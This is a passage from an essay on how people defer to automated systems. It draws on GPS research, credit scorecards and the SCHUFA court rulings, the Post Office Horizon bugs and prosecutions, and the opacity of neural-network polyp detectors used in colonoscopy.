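About three years later, 13 of the participants came back. Those who had used GPS more since then had declined more in map drawing (a correlation of −0.52) and on two other measures. Following the same people over time is a better design, but 13 is a very small sample, and Dahmani and Bohbot warn that some correlations may be spurious.

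They still think GPS use probably caused the decline, mainly because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction as worse. If poor navigators had turned to GPS for help, heavy users should have rated themselves lower. But this argument depends on people knowing how well they navigate, and these participants apparently did not. Their self-ratings were unrelated to their results in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse in the final test. People may well rely on GPS because they get lost easily, even if they don't report this on a questionnaire.

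*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of the environment (a correlation of −0.18) and a weaker self-reported sense of direction (−0.25). For wayfinding, the ability to choose and follow a route, the correlation was 0.07, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.41, so the data are compatible with moderate harm or moderate benefit. The review rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias.

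The studies that asked people about their GPS use all found that heavier users knew less about their surroundings. Among experiments that assigned people to use GPS or do without it, two found that GPS users knew less, two found that they knew more and two found no difference. In one of the two that found less knowledge, by Ishikawa and colleagues in 2008, people walked six routes, and those with GPS were worse at pointing back to the start and sketching the route than those who had first walked it with a guide. Such an experiment can show that people learn less about a particular route, but not that years of GPS use erode the ability to learn new ones.

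A later American study is evidence against such erosion. Yavuz, one of its researchers, told the psychology news site PsyPost that reported GPS use was not linked to how well people navigated new places with a map. The participants were mostly young adults, and this study also measured them at only one point in time. People also do not leave navigation entirely to GPS. In *How is GPS used?* (2024), respondents said they used it most often to estimate journey times and traffic, and used it less in places they knew.

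There is therefore fairly good evidence that heavy users of satellite navigation know less about their surroundings, but only weak evidence that the device causes this. The findings are less reassuring than those on calculators and arithmetic, because teachers kept giving ordinary arithmetic lessons, while few adults practise finding their way once a phone can do it for them.

### Benefits and costs

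Navigation devices get people to unfamiliar places quickly, and they have probably saved lives by guiding people to emergency help and keeping others from getting lost, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has counted those lives, so we can't strictly compare them with the 52 deaths. For ordinary journeys on well-mapped roads, though, the devices are clearly useful, and most mistakes only cause delays.

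Losing navigation skills matters most where the device can fail and getting lost is dangerous. Inuit hunters traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrifts and stars, and Dahmani and Bohbot point out that a direct GPS route across northern Canada doesn't account for whether the ground is safe. A city driver whose phone dies can usually ask for directions, but a doctor who has lost a skill may put a patient at risk.

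The serious incidents cluster in recognisable conditions, such as dirt roads in bad weather, lorries on roads built for cars, and complicated junctions at night. Drivers can be more careful in these places without giving up navigation elsewhere. Many devices show only a general reminder to pay attention at start-up, and research on warnings suggests such reminders do little. Lin and colleagues recommend that map companies leave a road out until they know its surface and headroom, and that routing software take account of the weather and the type of vehicle. If the Paxson family's account is right, none of this would have saved Paxson, and somebody needed to act on a report that Google had acknowledged almost two years earlier or put a barrier across the road.

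## The credit score

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt. Lenders use it to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. If a lender trusts a misleading score, the applicant may be refused a loan, whereas a driver who trusts a faulty map bears most of the consequences.

### How a scorecard works

Many scores come from a scorecard, a table that gives points for facts about a person. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, holds data on about 68 million people, or nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the national federation of consumer organisations. The agency's new score runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA publishes the points for all twelve of its criteria. The example below shows the method, using the real points for three criteria and invented applicants.

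| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults on file | None: 264 | None: 264 | One, settled 18 months ago: 135 |
| Time at current address | 12 years: 63 | 5 months: 0 | 22 years: 94 |
| Inquiries about current accounts and credit cards in the past year | None: 117 | Two: 44 | None: 117 |
| Total | 444 | 308 | 346 |

Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least 320 points. Anna and Clara get loans and Ben does not, although he has no defaults on file and Clara has one. Clara's long residence and lack of recent inquiries outweigh her default. A real lender would use all twelve criteria, usually consider income as well, and choose its own cut-off.

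To set the points, statisticians compare past borrowers who repaid with those who didn't. In a traditional scorecard, they often scale the points so that a fixed number of extra points doubles the odds of repayment. If a score of 600 means that 30 borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and 20 points double those odds, then

odds of repayment = 30 × 2^((score − 600) / 20).

At 620 points, the odds of repayment are 60 to 1. A lender who earns 500 euros on each repaid loan and loses 10,000 on each default breaks even at odds of 20 to 1, so a sensible cut-off would be about 588 points. All these figures are illustrative.

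Anyone can check the addition with a calculator, but the points come from other people's histories. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes scoring as based on the assumption that people will behave like others who share their characteristics. Whatever his reason for moving, Ben loses points because people who have recently moved default more often.

### How American lenders came to share a score

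The American company Fair, Isaac, now called FICO, began selling scorecards to individual lenders in the late 1950s. In 1989 it introduced a general-purpose score calculated from the files of a credit bureau (a company that collects borrowers' payment records). By 1991 all three national bureaus offered one. A lender could now buy a prediction of whether a stranger would repay, even if it had no statistics of its own.

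Mortgage lenders adopted the score after pressure from the companies that bought their loans. The US government had set up two of these companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to keep money available for housing. They buy mortgages from lenders, who can then use the money to make new loans. In July 1995 Freddie Mac advised lenders to give a basic review to borrowers with scores above 660, a comprehensive one to those between 620 and 660, and a particularly cautious one to those below 620. Fannie Mae also endorsed scores that year. Lenders who hoped to sell their loans had good reason to follow this advice, whatever they thought of the score.

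The cut-offs seem to have changed how carefully lenders looked at applicants. In 2010 economists led by Benjamin Keys reported that, among mortgages with little documentation of income, borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below, though a higher score should have meant slightly less risk. The economists concluded that lenders had screened people above the line less carefully because investors bought those loans more readily. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman later disputed investors' role, arguing that lenders had adopted the cut-off in response to Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guidelines. On either explanation, lenders relied on the score in place of checks that would have caught some bad loans.

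### Why wrong refusals go unnoticed

A lender cannot prove a credit score wrong from one borrower, whereas one division, checked against the correct answer, was enough to prove that the Pentium was faulty. At odds of 30 to 1, a lender expects one default among every 31 borrowers but cannot know which one it will be. Whether a particular borrower defaults or repays, the outcome is consistent with the prediction. To test the score, the lender has to count defaults among many borrowers. Among 3,100 such borrowers there should be about 100 defaults, give or take 20, so 200 would be strong evidence that the score was wrong.

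This test works only for people who got a loan. Suppose newcomers to a country typically score 560, which on the scale above implies that about 12% of them will default, when only 3% would. The lender turns them all away and loses the profit it would have made on most of them. Its records don't show the mistake, because they contain no repayments from people who were refused a loan. If the score had been too generous, the lender would have found out from missed payments within a year or two.

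The lender could test whether its refusals were right by lending to a random sample of these applicants. But if the score is right, each test loan will lose about 735 euros on average, so 200 loans would cost nearly 150,000 euros. A cheaper method is to check how refused applicants fared with other lenders, but this covers only people another lender accepted, and there will be few of them if every lender uses the same score.

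Lenders also have less reason to check a refusal than applicants would like. Suppose one refusal in ten is wrong, and a staff review costs 60 euros and catches half of the mistakes. If a good customer is worth 500 euros to the lender, the review is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 500, or 25 euros, so the lender skips it. If a wrong refusal also costs the applicant 3,000 euros, the review is worth 175 euros to the two of them together. Deferring to the score can therefore be rational for the lender and still leave people worse off, because the lender does not count the applicant's loss.

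### Errors in credit files

Even a well-designed scorecard gives a wrong total if the credit file is wrong. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, completed a national study of how often this happens. With help from a study associate, 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from the three main bureaus and disputed any errors that might affect their scores. Fair Isaac rescored the reports with potential errors, and the researchers compared the reports and scores from before and after the disputes (FTC, 2013).

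According to the law firm Hunton's summary of the results, 26% of participants found at least one error that might affect their score, and 5% had errors that could lead to worse terms for loans or insurance. Only 2.2% of reports had errors this serious, a lower share because each person had up to three reports and a serious error might appear in only one of them. The credit industry can therefore claim that nearly 98% of reports are materially accurate, and critics can respond that one person in twenty has a serious error in at least one report.

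Participants could only report mistakes they recognised, and had little reason to dispute mistakes in their favour. Some also had difficulty getting errors corrected. For its final report, the FTC went back to 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved, and 84 of them still believed their reports contained mistakes.

Newer figures are less rigorous. In 2021 the magazine publisher Consumer Reports asked nearly 6,000 volunteers to check their credit reports, and 34% found at least one error. Most of the errors were in personal details such as names and addresses, and nobody rescored the reports to see whether the errors had changed the scores.

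### Rights to see, correct and ask why

Before general-purpose credit scores existed, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave American borrowers the right to see and dispute the information in their files. Under the Act's current rules, a lender who refuses someone because of a credit report must say so, and the applicant can then get a free copy from the bureau and dispute any errors, as the FTC explained to the US Senate.

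The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its later amendments gave applicants a right to the specific reasons for a refusal. Under the regulation that implements the act, a lender has to name the main factors, such as missed payments or a short credit history, and cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

These rights make checking easier for applicants, who have the strongest motive to do it. An applicant can spot someone else's debt in the file more easily than a bank clerk can. But correction doesn't help people whose files are accurate and whose scores are still misleading. Ben did move five months ago, so he has nothing to correct. He would have to challenge the points, which agencies have kept secret for most of the score's history.

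### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender refused a loan to a German woman whom the court papers call OQ. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

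The data protection authority for the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA's calculation fell under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

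In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to OQ, and the bank generally wouldn't have known how it was calculated.

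An agency may still calculate decisive scores, but only if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or the law authorises it and provides safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

The ruling makes deference legally important because a credit score counts as an automated decision if a bank nearly always follows it, but may not if the bank treats it as one consideration among many. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that the CJEU relied on the German court's factual finding about how banks behave. There is still no general rule for how much influence a score must have to count, according to a later submission by vzbv, so lenders and agencies can still argue that a member of staff makes the real decision.

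### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The next case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she tried to find out why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good.

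An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained itself properly, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. She went to court again. A court-appointed expert recommended that Dun & Bradstreet disclose her data, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned her for each factor. He also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could verify the information.

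In February 2025 the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A formula alone is not enough, because most people cannot understand it. A description of every step is not enough either. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how different data would have changed the result. Ben's lender could tell him that with one inquiry instead of two, he would have had 346 points and got the loan.

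Companies can still claim trade secrecy, but they must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. This outside review is a stronger safeguard than a company's own account, which in this case did not match the outcome. It is also slow, as the ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court had found in the woman's favour in a dispute over a contract worth 120 euros a year.

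### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Machine learning makes a credit score harder to explain briefly. A machine-learned model can combine hundreds of variables instead of assigning fixed points to each fact, so a recent move might count heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for another. Some models, such as neural networks, are hard even for their makers to interpret, unlike a scorecard that its makers understand but keep as a trade secret. Lenders can use other software to estimate which facts mattered most, but these estimates may be misleading.

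Such models are not exempt from the law. The right to an explanation recognised by the CJEU covers automated decisions whatever the method, and in 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex to interpret. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so they will have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight once those provisions apply.

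In July 2025 the head of the agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that the two companies would accept VantageScore 4.0 as an alternative to the traditional FICO score. VantageScore's developers used machine learning to build the scorecards for people without recent credit activity. Thirty years after Freddie Mac's letter, the scores lenders rely on still depend partly on which ones the two companies accept.

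SCHUFA has simplified its credit score. Twelve criteria replaced about 250 data points, as PwC Legal notes, and consumers now see the same score as companies. SCHUFA launched the published scorecard on 17 March 2026, and by 20 April more than 900,000 new users had registered to see their data, according to the business information association BIIA (2026).

Complaints continued despite the system's openness. vzbv examined cases that people brought to German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people's ratings fell when the system changed, although their finances had stayed the same. One man with more than 300,000 euros in available funds and no debts had a score of 695. Others objected to losing points for moving house or for changing banks to avoid fees. Advisers selected especially striking cases, so the cases do not show how common such problems are.

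The published points show what some of these people faced. Someone without a credit card gets 24 points on SCHUFA's criterion for the age of the oldest card. A person who takes out a first card gets none for six months, then 14, and still only 23 after a year. Readers can easily check this arithmetic and see why a cautious person might resent it. But to challenge the rule itself, they would need repayment data for thousands of people, which SCHUFA's explanation of the points does not include.

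The agency can also change how it calculates everyone's score at once. SCHUFA says it has cut the weight of inquiries from 40% of its existing bank score to about 20%, partly because more people now shop online. That may well be an improvement, but it means that a person's score can change even when their circumstances and behavior haven't.

German lawmakers have since tightened the rules. A new section of the data protection act will regulate scoring in detail from November 2026. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) opposed an earlier draft's ban on any use of address data. A new consumer credit law takes effect on 20 November. The research institute iff (2026) says the law's revised rules on credit checks focus more on automated processes and give more weight to whether the borrower can afford to repay.

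### Consistency and access

Scores have advantages over the judgement of a loan officer, who may be tired, prejudiced or unfamiliar with people unlike the bank's usual customers. Two people with identical files get the same score at every branch. Scores are also cheap, so lenders can afford to consider small loans and applicants they have never met. In a 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, concluded that scoring had probably made credit more available and cheaper, and that scores predicted risk in all the major demographic groups it studied.

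The same report found that Black and Hispanic Americans had lower scores on average, so lenders who apply the same cut-off to everyone still refuse them more often. It also found that recent immigrants had somewhat lower scores than their later repayment justified, apparently because their short credit histories resembled those of young people. The Federal Reserve could measure this only for immigrants who had obtained credit.

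In an earlier position paper, vzbv (2023) objected that the forecast is determined by a statistical comparison rather than by a person's own finances. That fairly describes every score, but a loan officer also generalises from past customers, using less data and keeping no record of how they did it. The objection is most persuasive when the applicant has good evidence that the score leaves out. The man with 300,000 euros could quickly show a lender his bank statement, but that would help him only if someone there was allowed to overrule the score.

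## The Horizon accounting system at the British Post Office

Horizon is the till and accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches across the United Kingdom in late 1999. The British firm ICL, later part of the Japanese company Fujitsu, designed and ran it. Prosecutors relied on its records to convict hundreds of people of theft, fraud and false accounting, and the courts and Parliament have since quashed those convictions. Horizon might seem about as safe to trust as a calculator because most of its calculations are simple additions and subtractions of money and stock.

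### How branches came up short

Self-employed subpostmasters run most Post Office branches, often alongside a shop. More than 500 of them sued the Post Office in *Bates v Post Office*. The High Court judge, Fraser (2019), explains in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* that Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, then calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. Every four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and compared the totals with Horizon's figures.

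Suppose a branch starts with £20,000, takes in £45,000 and pays out £50,000, so it should hold £15,000. If a fault records one receipt of £2,000 twice, Horizon will show £17,000, and the branch will appear to be £2,000 short although no money is missing. The same shortfall would appear if an assistant had stolen £2,000.

The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for shortfalls, and many covered them with their own money. Others signed accounts that showed the missing cash as present, because they had to complete the accounts to keep trading. They could then be charged with false accounting. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted most of the cases itself, although it was also the supposed victim.

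Prosecutors charged about 1,000 people, of whom all but 50 to 60 were convicted and about 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Peter Huxham, a postmaster in Devon, was sentenced to eight months over a £16,000 shortfall. His marriage broke down, he struggled with alcoholism, and in 2020 police found him dead at home, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*.

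The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and the total had reached about 100 by May 2024, when Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds more at once. Ministers accepted that the act might clear some guilty people, since nobody would re-examine each case. The act excluded prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The DWP had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and in July 2026 campaigners were still waiting for it to finish reviewing those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

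By 31 July 2026, more than 13,300 claimants had received about £1,666 million in compensation, according to the government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Most had never been convicted. More than £1 billion of the money went through a scheme for people who had suffered shortfalls.

### The Dalmellington bug

Some villages have a post office for only a few hours a week, in a van or a village hall. The subpostmaster of a larger branch runs it and supplies it with cash in barcoded pouches. In October 2015 the subpostmaster at Dalmellington, in Scotland, tried to transfer £8,000 to one of these small branches, and Horizon recorded £32,000. Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, explains how this happened:

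1. When a user logged on, Horizon ran a short program, or script, that should have closed when it finished.
2. If Horizon then logged the user out automatically, the log-out script failed to close the log-on script, which stayed on a list of unfinished tasks.
3. The user logged back in and recorded the £8,000 transfer. Horizon treated a transfer as complete only if the list of unfinished tasks was empty. Because of the leftover script it was not, so the delivery screen stayed open and the Enter key still worked.
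4. Each further press of Enter repeated the last part of the transfer, which recorded another £8,000 and printed another receipt. The user pressed Enter three more times.

Only £8,000 had moved, so the records were wrong by £24,000. If Horizon entered the extra sums as cash received, the branch would appear to be £24,000 short. The error came from incorrect instructions in the software, which Horizon had followed exactly.

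Fujitsu then searched its records for pouches that appeared more than once and found 112 possible cases since February 2010, 65 of them in the first year. Subpostmasters or the Post Office had corrected 108 of these at the time, and Fraser saw no evidence that the bug had left any subpostmaster with a loss.

But the corrections also helped keep the bug hidden. A duplicate caused by the bug looked exactly like one from someone entering the same pouch twice, so staff could correct each one without asking why it had happened. Only one call about the problem reached Fujitsu's specialist support team in almost six years. Fujitsu released a fix in January 2016, three months after that call.

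### Why repeatable faults stayed hidden

Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) has 29 entries on faults from 1999 to 2018, some of which could not affect branch accounts. Many could in principle be reproduced, but less easily than the Pentium bug. The Dalmellington bug, for example, depended on a leftover script that did not appear on any screen. If a subpostmaster had repeated the transfer without first being logged out automatically, it would have worked properly.

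Another fault was diagnosed only after a branch's report reached Fujitsu. In late 2010 Horizon failed to delete some old records of unresolved differences in branch accounts. Because the accounting periods had the same numbers each year, the old figures reappeared twelve months later. One branch seemed to have lost £9,799.88 and another to have gained £3,100. The two branches with the largest discrepancies told the Post Office, which wrote off the sums but didn't ask Fujitsu to investigate. The old figures appeared again the next year, and this time a branch's report reached Fujitsu, on 25 February 2013. Its engineers had found the cause by 28 February.

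The fault had affected branches for more than a year before anyone with the right access looked for it, and then took three days to diagnose. Subpostmasters had the strongest motive to look, but they could not read the code or Fujitsu's internal error reports. Fujitsu's engineers could read both, but often didn't hear about a problem. The Post Office could order an investigation, but it tended to assume that the subpostmaster had made a mistake or stolen the money.

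Subpostmasters did not know about faults in Horizon even when engineers did. In an older version of the system, the terminals in a branch sometimes failed to copy data to one another, so a transfer of cash within the branch could appear twice. Nobody had warned the branches about this problem, although a Fujitsu employee wrote in 2006 that it had "been around for years" and affected several branches most weeks.

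### What the keystroke records showed

Fujitsu kept a secure record of every keystroke made in a branch. The Post Office seldom consulted this audit data in disputes and relied mainly on summaries in other systems.

A case from Lepton, in Yorkshire, shows the difference. In October 2012 a customer paid a phone bill of £76.09 and, according to the summary data, the subpostmaster then cancelled the payment. The Post Office billed him for the amount. He paid, but he denied cancelling anything and hired a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster was right. Few people would hire an accountant over £76, and Fraser points out that the error would not have come to light if this man had paid without challenging it.

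Fujitsu charged the Post Office hundreds of pounds for each request for audit data beyond a certain number a year. The subpostmasters' own expert agreed that checking this data for every routine correction would be too slow and expensive. Fraser accepted this, but ruled that the Post Office should have checked the data whenever there was a serious dispute, and certainly before prosecuting anyone.

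The formula for when a check is worth its cost supports him. Suppose a request costs £400, a branch appears to be £20,000 short, and the audit data would expose 90% of software faults. The request is then worth making if the chance of a fault is above about 2%, even without counting the harm of a wrongful conviction. But the Post Office had less reason to pay for a check when someone else bore the loss, as does a lender deciding whether to review a refusal.

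The Post Office argued that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to be the cause of a shortfall. The system was accurate on average. It handled about six million transactions a day, and the subpostmasters' expert called its later version "relatively robust". But average accuracy is little guide to whether Horizon was right in the cases that reached court. Suppose that, out of every 10,000 branch accounts, software faults make one look seriously short and theft makes two seriously short. With 12,000 branches each producing 12 accounts a year, faults would cause about 14 serious shortfalls a year and theft about 29. Horizon would be right for about 99.99% of accounts, but a prosecutor who charged every subpostmaster with a serious shortfall would be wrong one time in three.

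### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made it harder for defendants to raise this possibility. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended that Parliament repeal the section because it thought the requirement was increasingly impractical for complex systems. It cited an academic's view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. The Dalmellington bug was a software error that wasn't immediately obvious and looked like a typing mistake.

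Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 without replacing it, and the courts went back to an older common law presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

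The barrister Mason (2025) notes in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that defendants can rebut the presumption that a computer was working properly. If a defendant produces evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. But the best evidence was in Fujitsu's error reports and audit data, which were harder for subpostmasters to get than credit files are for American borrowers. A subpostmaster had to give the court a specific reason to doubt Horizon, and it was hard to find one without seeing the records.

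There is a reasonable case for some such presumption. Without one, a driver accused of speeding could demand proof that every piece of software involved had worked, and courts hear many such cases. The government's review ran from January to April 2025 and covered both these high-volume prosecutions and complex fraud. It also aimed to allow for the growing use of AI, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025).

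In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, the legal researchers Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argued that both section 69 and the presumption were outdated, because the criminal justice system now uses software whose outputs are only probable. Their examples include biometric identification of suspects and witness statements written with generative AI. Showing that such a tool was working properly would not be enough, since it can work as its makers intended and still identify the wrong person.

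In September 2026 the government's website still listed the review as closed, with no outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in force. Meanwhile, Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* reports that the Home Office plans to let police use AI to sort and summarise evidence for disclosure, the process by which the prosecution gives the defence any material that might help it. Rebecca Smart, a criminal lawyer, warned in the article that people might treat flawed automated outputs as neutral and impossible to challenge. The plan could save thousands of hours, but a defendant may find it hard to notice that a summary has left out a useful document.

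### Whether the software or the people were at fault

Arguably, Horizon was a scandal about dishonesty and withheld evidence and had little to do with trust in software. A lot of evidence supports this view. In 2010 another bug affected about 60 branches. If a subpostmaster pressed "cancel" while balancing the accounts and then carried on, a discrepancy vanished from the branch's screen but stayed in the central accounts. Internal notes recorded a concern that publicity about the bug might affect "ongoing legal cases". Fraser found there could be no proper explanation for keeping the bug secret. He also found that a senior Fujitsu employee, who knew the company could insert transactions into branch accounts remotely, had given the court the impression that it could not.

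The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the subpostmasters' case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Fraser compared its denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat", the Law Gazette reported. The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs.

The public inquiry has so far reached similar conclusions. In the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that Fujitsu employees knew Horizon had bugs and that Post Office officials should have known. He wrote that the Post Office had nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also reported 13 suicides and criticised long delays in compensation. He left the question of blame to a later volume (The Independent, *First Post Office inquiry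 report stops short of attributing blame*). The police hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but the officer in charge has warned that this could take up to five years longer without more money (Computer Weekly, *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*).

This argument explains the convictions. Software faults alone could not have led to them, and many of the cases would have collapsed if the Post Office had disclosed the bugs it knew about and checked the audit data. But the argument doesn't show that deference was harmless. Concealment worked because investigators, lawyers and courts accepted Horizon's figures without independent evidence. Many defendants pleaded guilty, often to avoid a more serious charge, because they saw little chance of persuading a jury that the computer was wrong. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former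 chief executive, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting". She has an obvious interest in saying so, but if that is true, she deferred to Horizon too.

Even with honest disclosure, neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office could have told a court about the Dalmellington bug between 2010 and late 2015, because neither knew it existed. A subpostmaster accused of stealing the missing money would have needed the keystroke records and an expert to work out why the same pouch appeared in them four times.

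## A polyp detector in the colonoscopy room

Once a Fujitsu engineer had the right records, finding the cause of a Horizon fault could take as little as three days, because people had written the software's instructions. Developers train an artificial neural network by adjusting its numbers, often millions of them, until it does well on examples. They don't write its rules, and even they may not be able to say why it works.

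Polyp detectors are a good case for studying this opacity because they are otherwise modest tools. A detector does one narrow job, takes no action of its own, and shows its output immediately to a trained doctor.

### How a detector works

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera through the colon and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (2026), and small or flat ones are especially easy to miss.

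The detector analyses the live video and draws a coloured box around anything that resembles a polyp. The endoscopist looks at the spot and decides whether to remove the tissue, which a laboratory can then examine. If the box surrounds a harmless fold, the doctor usually loses only a moment. But if the detector misses a polyp, only the endoscopist's own search can catch it. A missed adenoma may go unnoticed until it becomes cancer years later.

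### Weights that give no reasons

Most detectors are convolutional neural networks. In the first layer, the network slides small grids of numbers, called weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies the brightness of each pixel by the matching weight and adds up the results. For example, a row of weights −1, 0 and 1 gives 80 for pixels of brightness 10, 10 and 90, but 0 for three pixels of equal brightness. This row therefore picks out vertical edges. Later layers combine these totals in similar ways until the network produces a score for each part of the image. If a score is high enough, the software draws a box.

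Developers set the weights by training the network on many images in which people have marked the polyps. A training program repeatedly changes each weight slightly to reduce the network's errors. Once training is over and the weights are fixed, the detector can run deterministically.

The detector is still opaque, because an engineer could print every weight and follow every multiplication without finding a reason that a doctor could check, such as an irregular surface. Nobody can sensibly dispute a weight of 0.37 inside a network the way Ben could dispute the points he lost for moving house. Although publication ended the secrecy of SCHUFA's points, publishing the detector's weights would not help doctors understand its decisions.

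The definition of opacity in *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) separates these problems. A process is opaque to people who cannot access and survey all the steps that would justify its result, where surveying means checking them all in a finite time. Trade secrecy blocks access. Full access to a neural network doesn't help, because there are too many steps for a person to survey. Large scientific simulations also have too many steps to survey, but a scientist can usually explain why each equation is there.

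The endoscopist can judge a polyp inside a box drawn by the detector without knowing why the network flagged it. The network's opacity matters more for the rest of the image, because nobody can read the weights and predict which polyps the detector will miss.

### Trust without an explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone understood how it relieved pain. Durán and Formanek defend a similar kind of trust in computers, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives correct results most of the time, even if they can't follow its steps. There are four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

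- verification and validation, which test whether the program does what its makers specified and whether its results fit the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the history of successful and failed uses
- the knowledge of experts in the field.

A good score on past cases is not enough. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Durán argues that this score gave nobody a reason to believe a person was a criminal because of their face. Developers can produce high accuracy by selecting photographs and adjusting settings, so a result also needs support from sound scientific practice and from experts who can challenge it.

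Polyp detectors have stronger support, because pathologists can examine the removed tissue under a microscope and there is good evidence that removing adenomas prevents cancer.

### The record in trials

Researchers usually judge detectors by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to later develop bowel cancer or die of it.

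*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026) combined 48 randomized trials with 38,986 patients. Two of the detectors, ENDO-AID and GI Genius, raised the adenoma detection rate by a relative 26% (margin of error 14% to 40%) and 15%. A clinic that finds adenomas in 30 of every 100 patients would therefore find them in about 38 with ENDO-AID, or 34 or 35 with GI Genius.

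Detectors have also done well in a large test in ordinary practice. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied US Veterans Health Administration hospitals, where randomly selected facilities received GI Genius. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities with the device and fell slightly, from 51.8% to 51.1%, at 97 without it.

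Half of the 124 endoscopists in a follow-up survey thought the device gave too many false alarms, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Yet after adjustment, doctors with the device removed harmless tissue about as often as doctors without it. Those with the device seem to have looked at its boxes and dismissed many of them rather than deferring to it. Other studies are less reassuring. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless.

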